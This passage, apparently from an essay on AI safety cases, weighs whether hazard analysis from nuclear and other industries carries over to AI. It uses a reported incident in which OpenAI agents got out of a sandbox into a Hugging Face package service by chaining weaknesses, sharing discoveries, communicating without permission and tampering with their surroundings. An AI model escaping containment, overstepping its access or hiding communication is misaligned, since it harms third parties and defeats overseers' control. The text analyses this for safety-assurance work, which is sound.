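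The number of hazards missing from an analysis depends on how fast new ones appear and how long analysts take to find them. If an AI system gains two new hazards a month and analysts need an average of three months to find each, about six will be missing on average. If a plant gains one a year and its analysts are equally quick, its list will be missing one about a quarter of the time. Neither list can be kept complete, but the plant's comes much closer. If the AI developer's analysts needed only a week to find each hazard, the average number missing would fall to about one half.

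This difference is one of degree, and developers can narrow it by testing changes before making them, keeping old versions available to customers, or training new models more slowly. OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident. Lee and colleagues found that 10% or fewer of the studies they reviewed linked safety claims to monitoring and decisions after release, so there is much room to shorten the delay. The delay also depends on whether a report reaches someone who can act on it. OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sighting of the agents' messages and the break-in.

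### Do the established methods carry over?

Lee and colleagues write that traditional safety cases rely on "a full hazard enumeration prior to operation", and that this is infeasible for AI. They are probably right about AI but wrong about traditional safety cases, since nuclear engineers had given up on exhaustive lists by 1981. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they accept that uncertainty is not unique to AI, and say that AI differs in when the uncertainty arises and in that it never ends. On that account the difference is mostly one of degree, since nuclear regulators also ask operators to keep looking for what their analyses left out.

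Engineers who specialise in safety cases tend to think that their methods still apply. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that AI researchers adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. In their view, AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one part of the argument for its safety. Habli also co-wrote the 2025 "BIG argument" (balanced, integrated and grounded), which applies long-established principles of safety assurance to all kinds of AI, including general-purpose models.

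Feakins and colleagues also point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by their success in other industries, which only works if some of those industries' techniques carry over to AI. This gives supporters of AI safety cases a good reason to learn the older techniques, but it doesn't show that the techniques work on AI, since one could equally conclude that AI safety cases are a mistake. Feakins and colleagues expect some techniques, especially quantitative ones, to be hard to apply, and concede that it is unclear which hazardous events developers should identify. In their own sample argument, they conclude that an AI system will not lead to catastrophe after considering two examples, deception by the model and help with weapons of mass destruction. Two examples are enough for an illustration, but a real safety case would need a reason to believe that nothing else could cause a catastrophe.

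The Hugging Face incident gives some support to their optimism, because nothing about AI made it impossible to ask the relevant questions beforehand. A HAZOP team with a drawing of the test environment would have reached the line between the sandbox and the package service. The guide word "reverse" might have led them to ask what happens if agents put information into the service instead of taking packages out. Applying "no" to "the agent finds a solution" raises the question of what an agent does when there isn't one. Such questions are easy to think of after the event, though, and a real team might have dismissed the answers as improbable.

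The team could not have listed the flaws in the package service, because nobody knew of them. It could still have assumed that the service would fail somehow and asked for a second, independent barrier. Like the relief valve on the tank, that barrier would protect against many flaws at once. OpenAI has since adopted this principle for its research systems.

The older methods are weaker where they rely on faults being independent. At Three Mile Island, a stuck valve and two closed ones coincided by chance. OpenAI's agents looked for combinations of weaknesses, shared what they found and tried again when a route closed. According to the technical report, such agents can join weaknesses into a path that someone assessing them one at a time may not see. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate flaws would have given a small number that meant very little. Security engineers know this problem,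 but it usually comes from people outside the system. Here the system under analysis did the searching, and it had general enough abilities to use whatever it found.

That combination is the best argument for a difference in kind. A drug is hard to take apart but doesn't look for gaps in the trial, and although a human attacker does, nobody can run a thousand copies of him that share their discoveries within hours. But the incident leaves open whether enough work could justify a claim about such a system. OpenAI hadn't used several known measures, including its monitoring of the agents' reasoning, so nobody has yet seen how well a thorough effort would do.

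Others put the burden of proof on developers. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), they list comprehensive threat modelling among the assumptions behind tests of AI models, and argue that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions well. They want regulators to halt development when the justification is inadequate. Someone can accept this argument without believing that AI differs in kind, because it concerns what developers can show today. A sceptic about completeness should still say what evidence would be adequate, because otherwise nobody could ever meet the demand.

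Any such evidence would have to cover more than releases. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a safety case for release would not have applied to it. OpenAI traced two of the model's behaviors to training: tampering with its surroundings and communicating without permission. Both became more common as training went on. In September 2026 the company proposed safety cases for training too. An analyst writing a safety case for training has to list the hazards of a model that does not exist yet, and can check the list against the model only as it develops.
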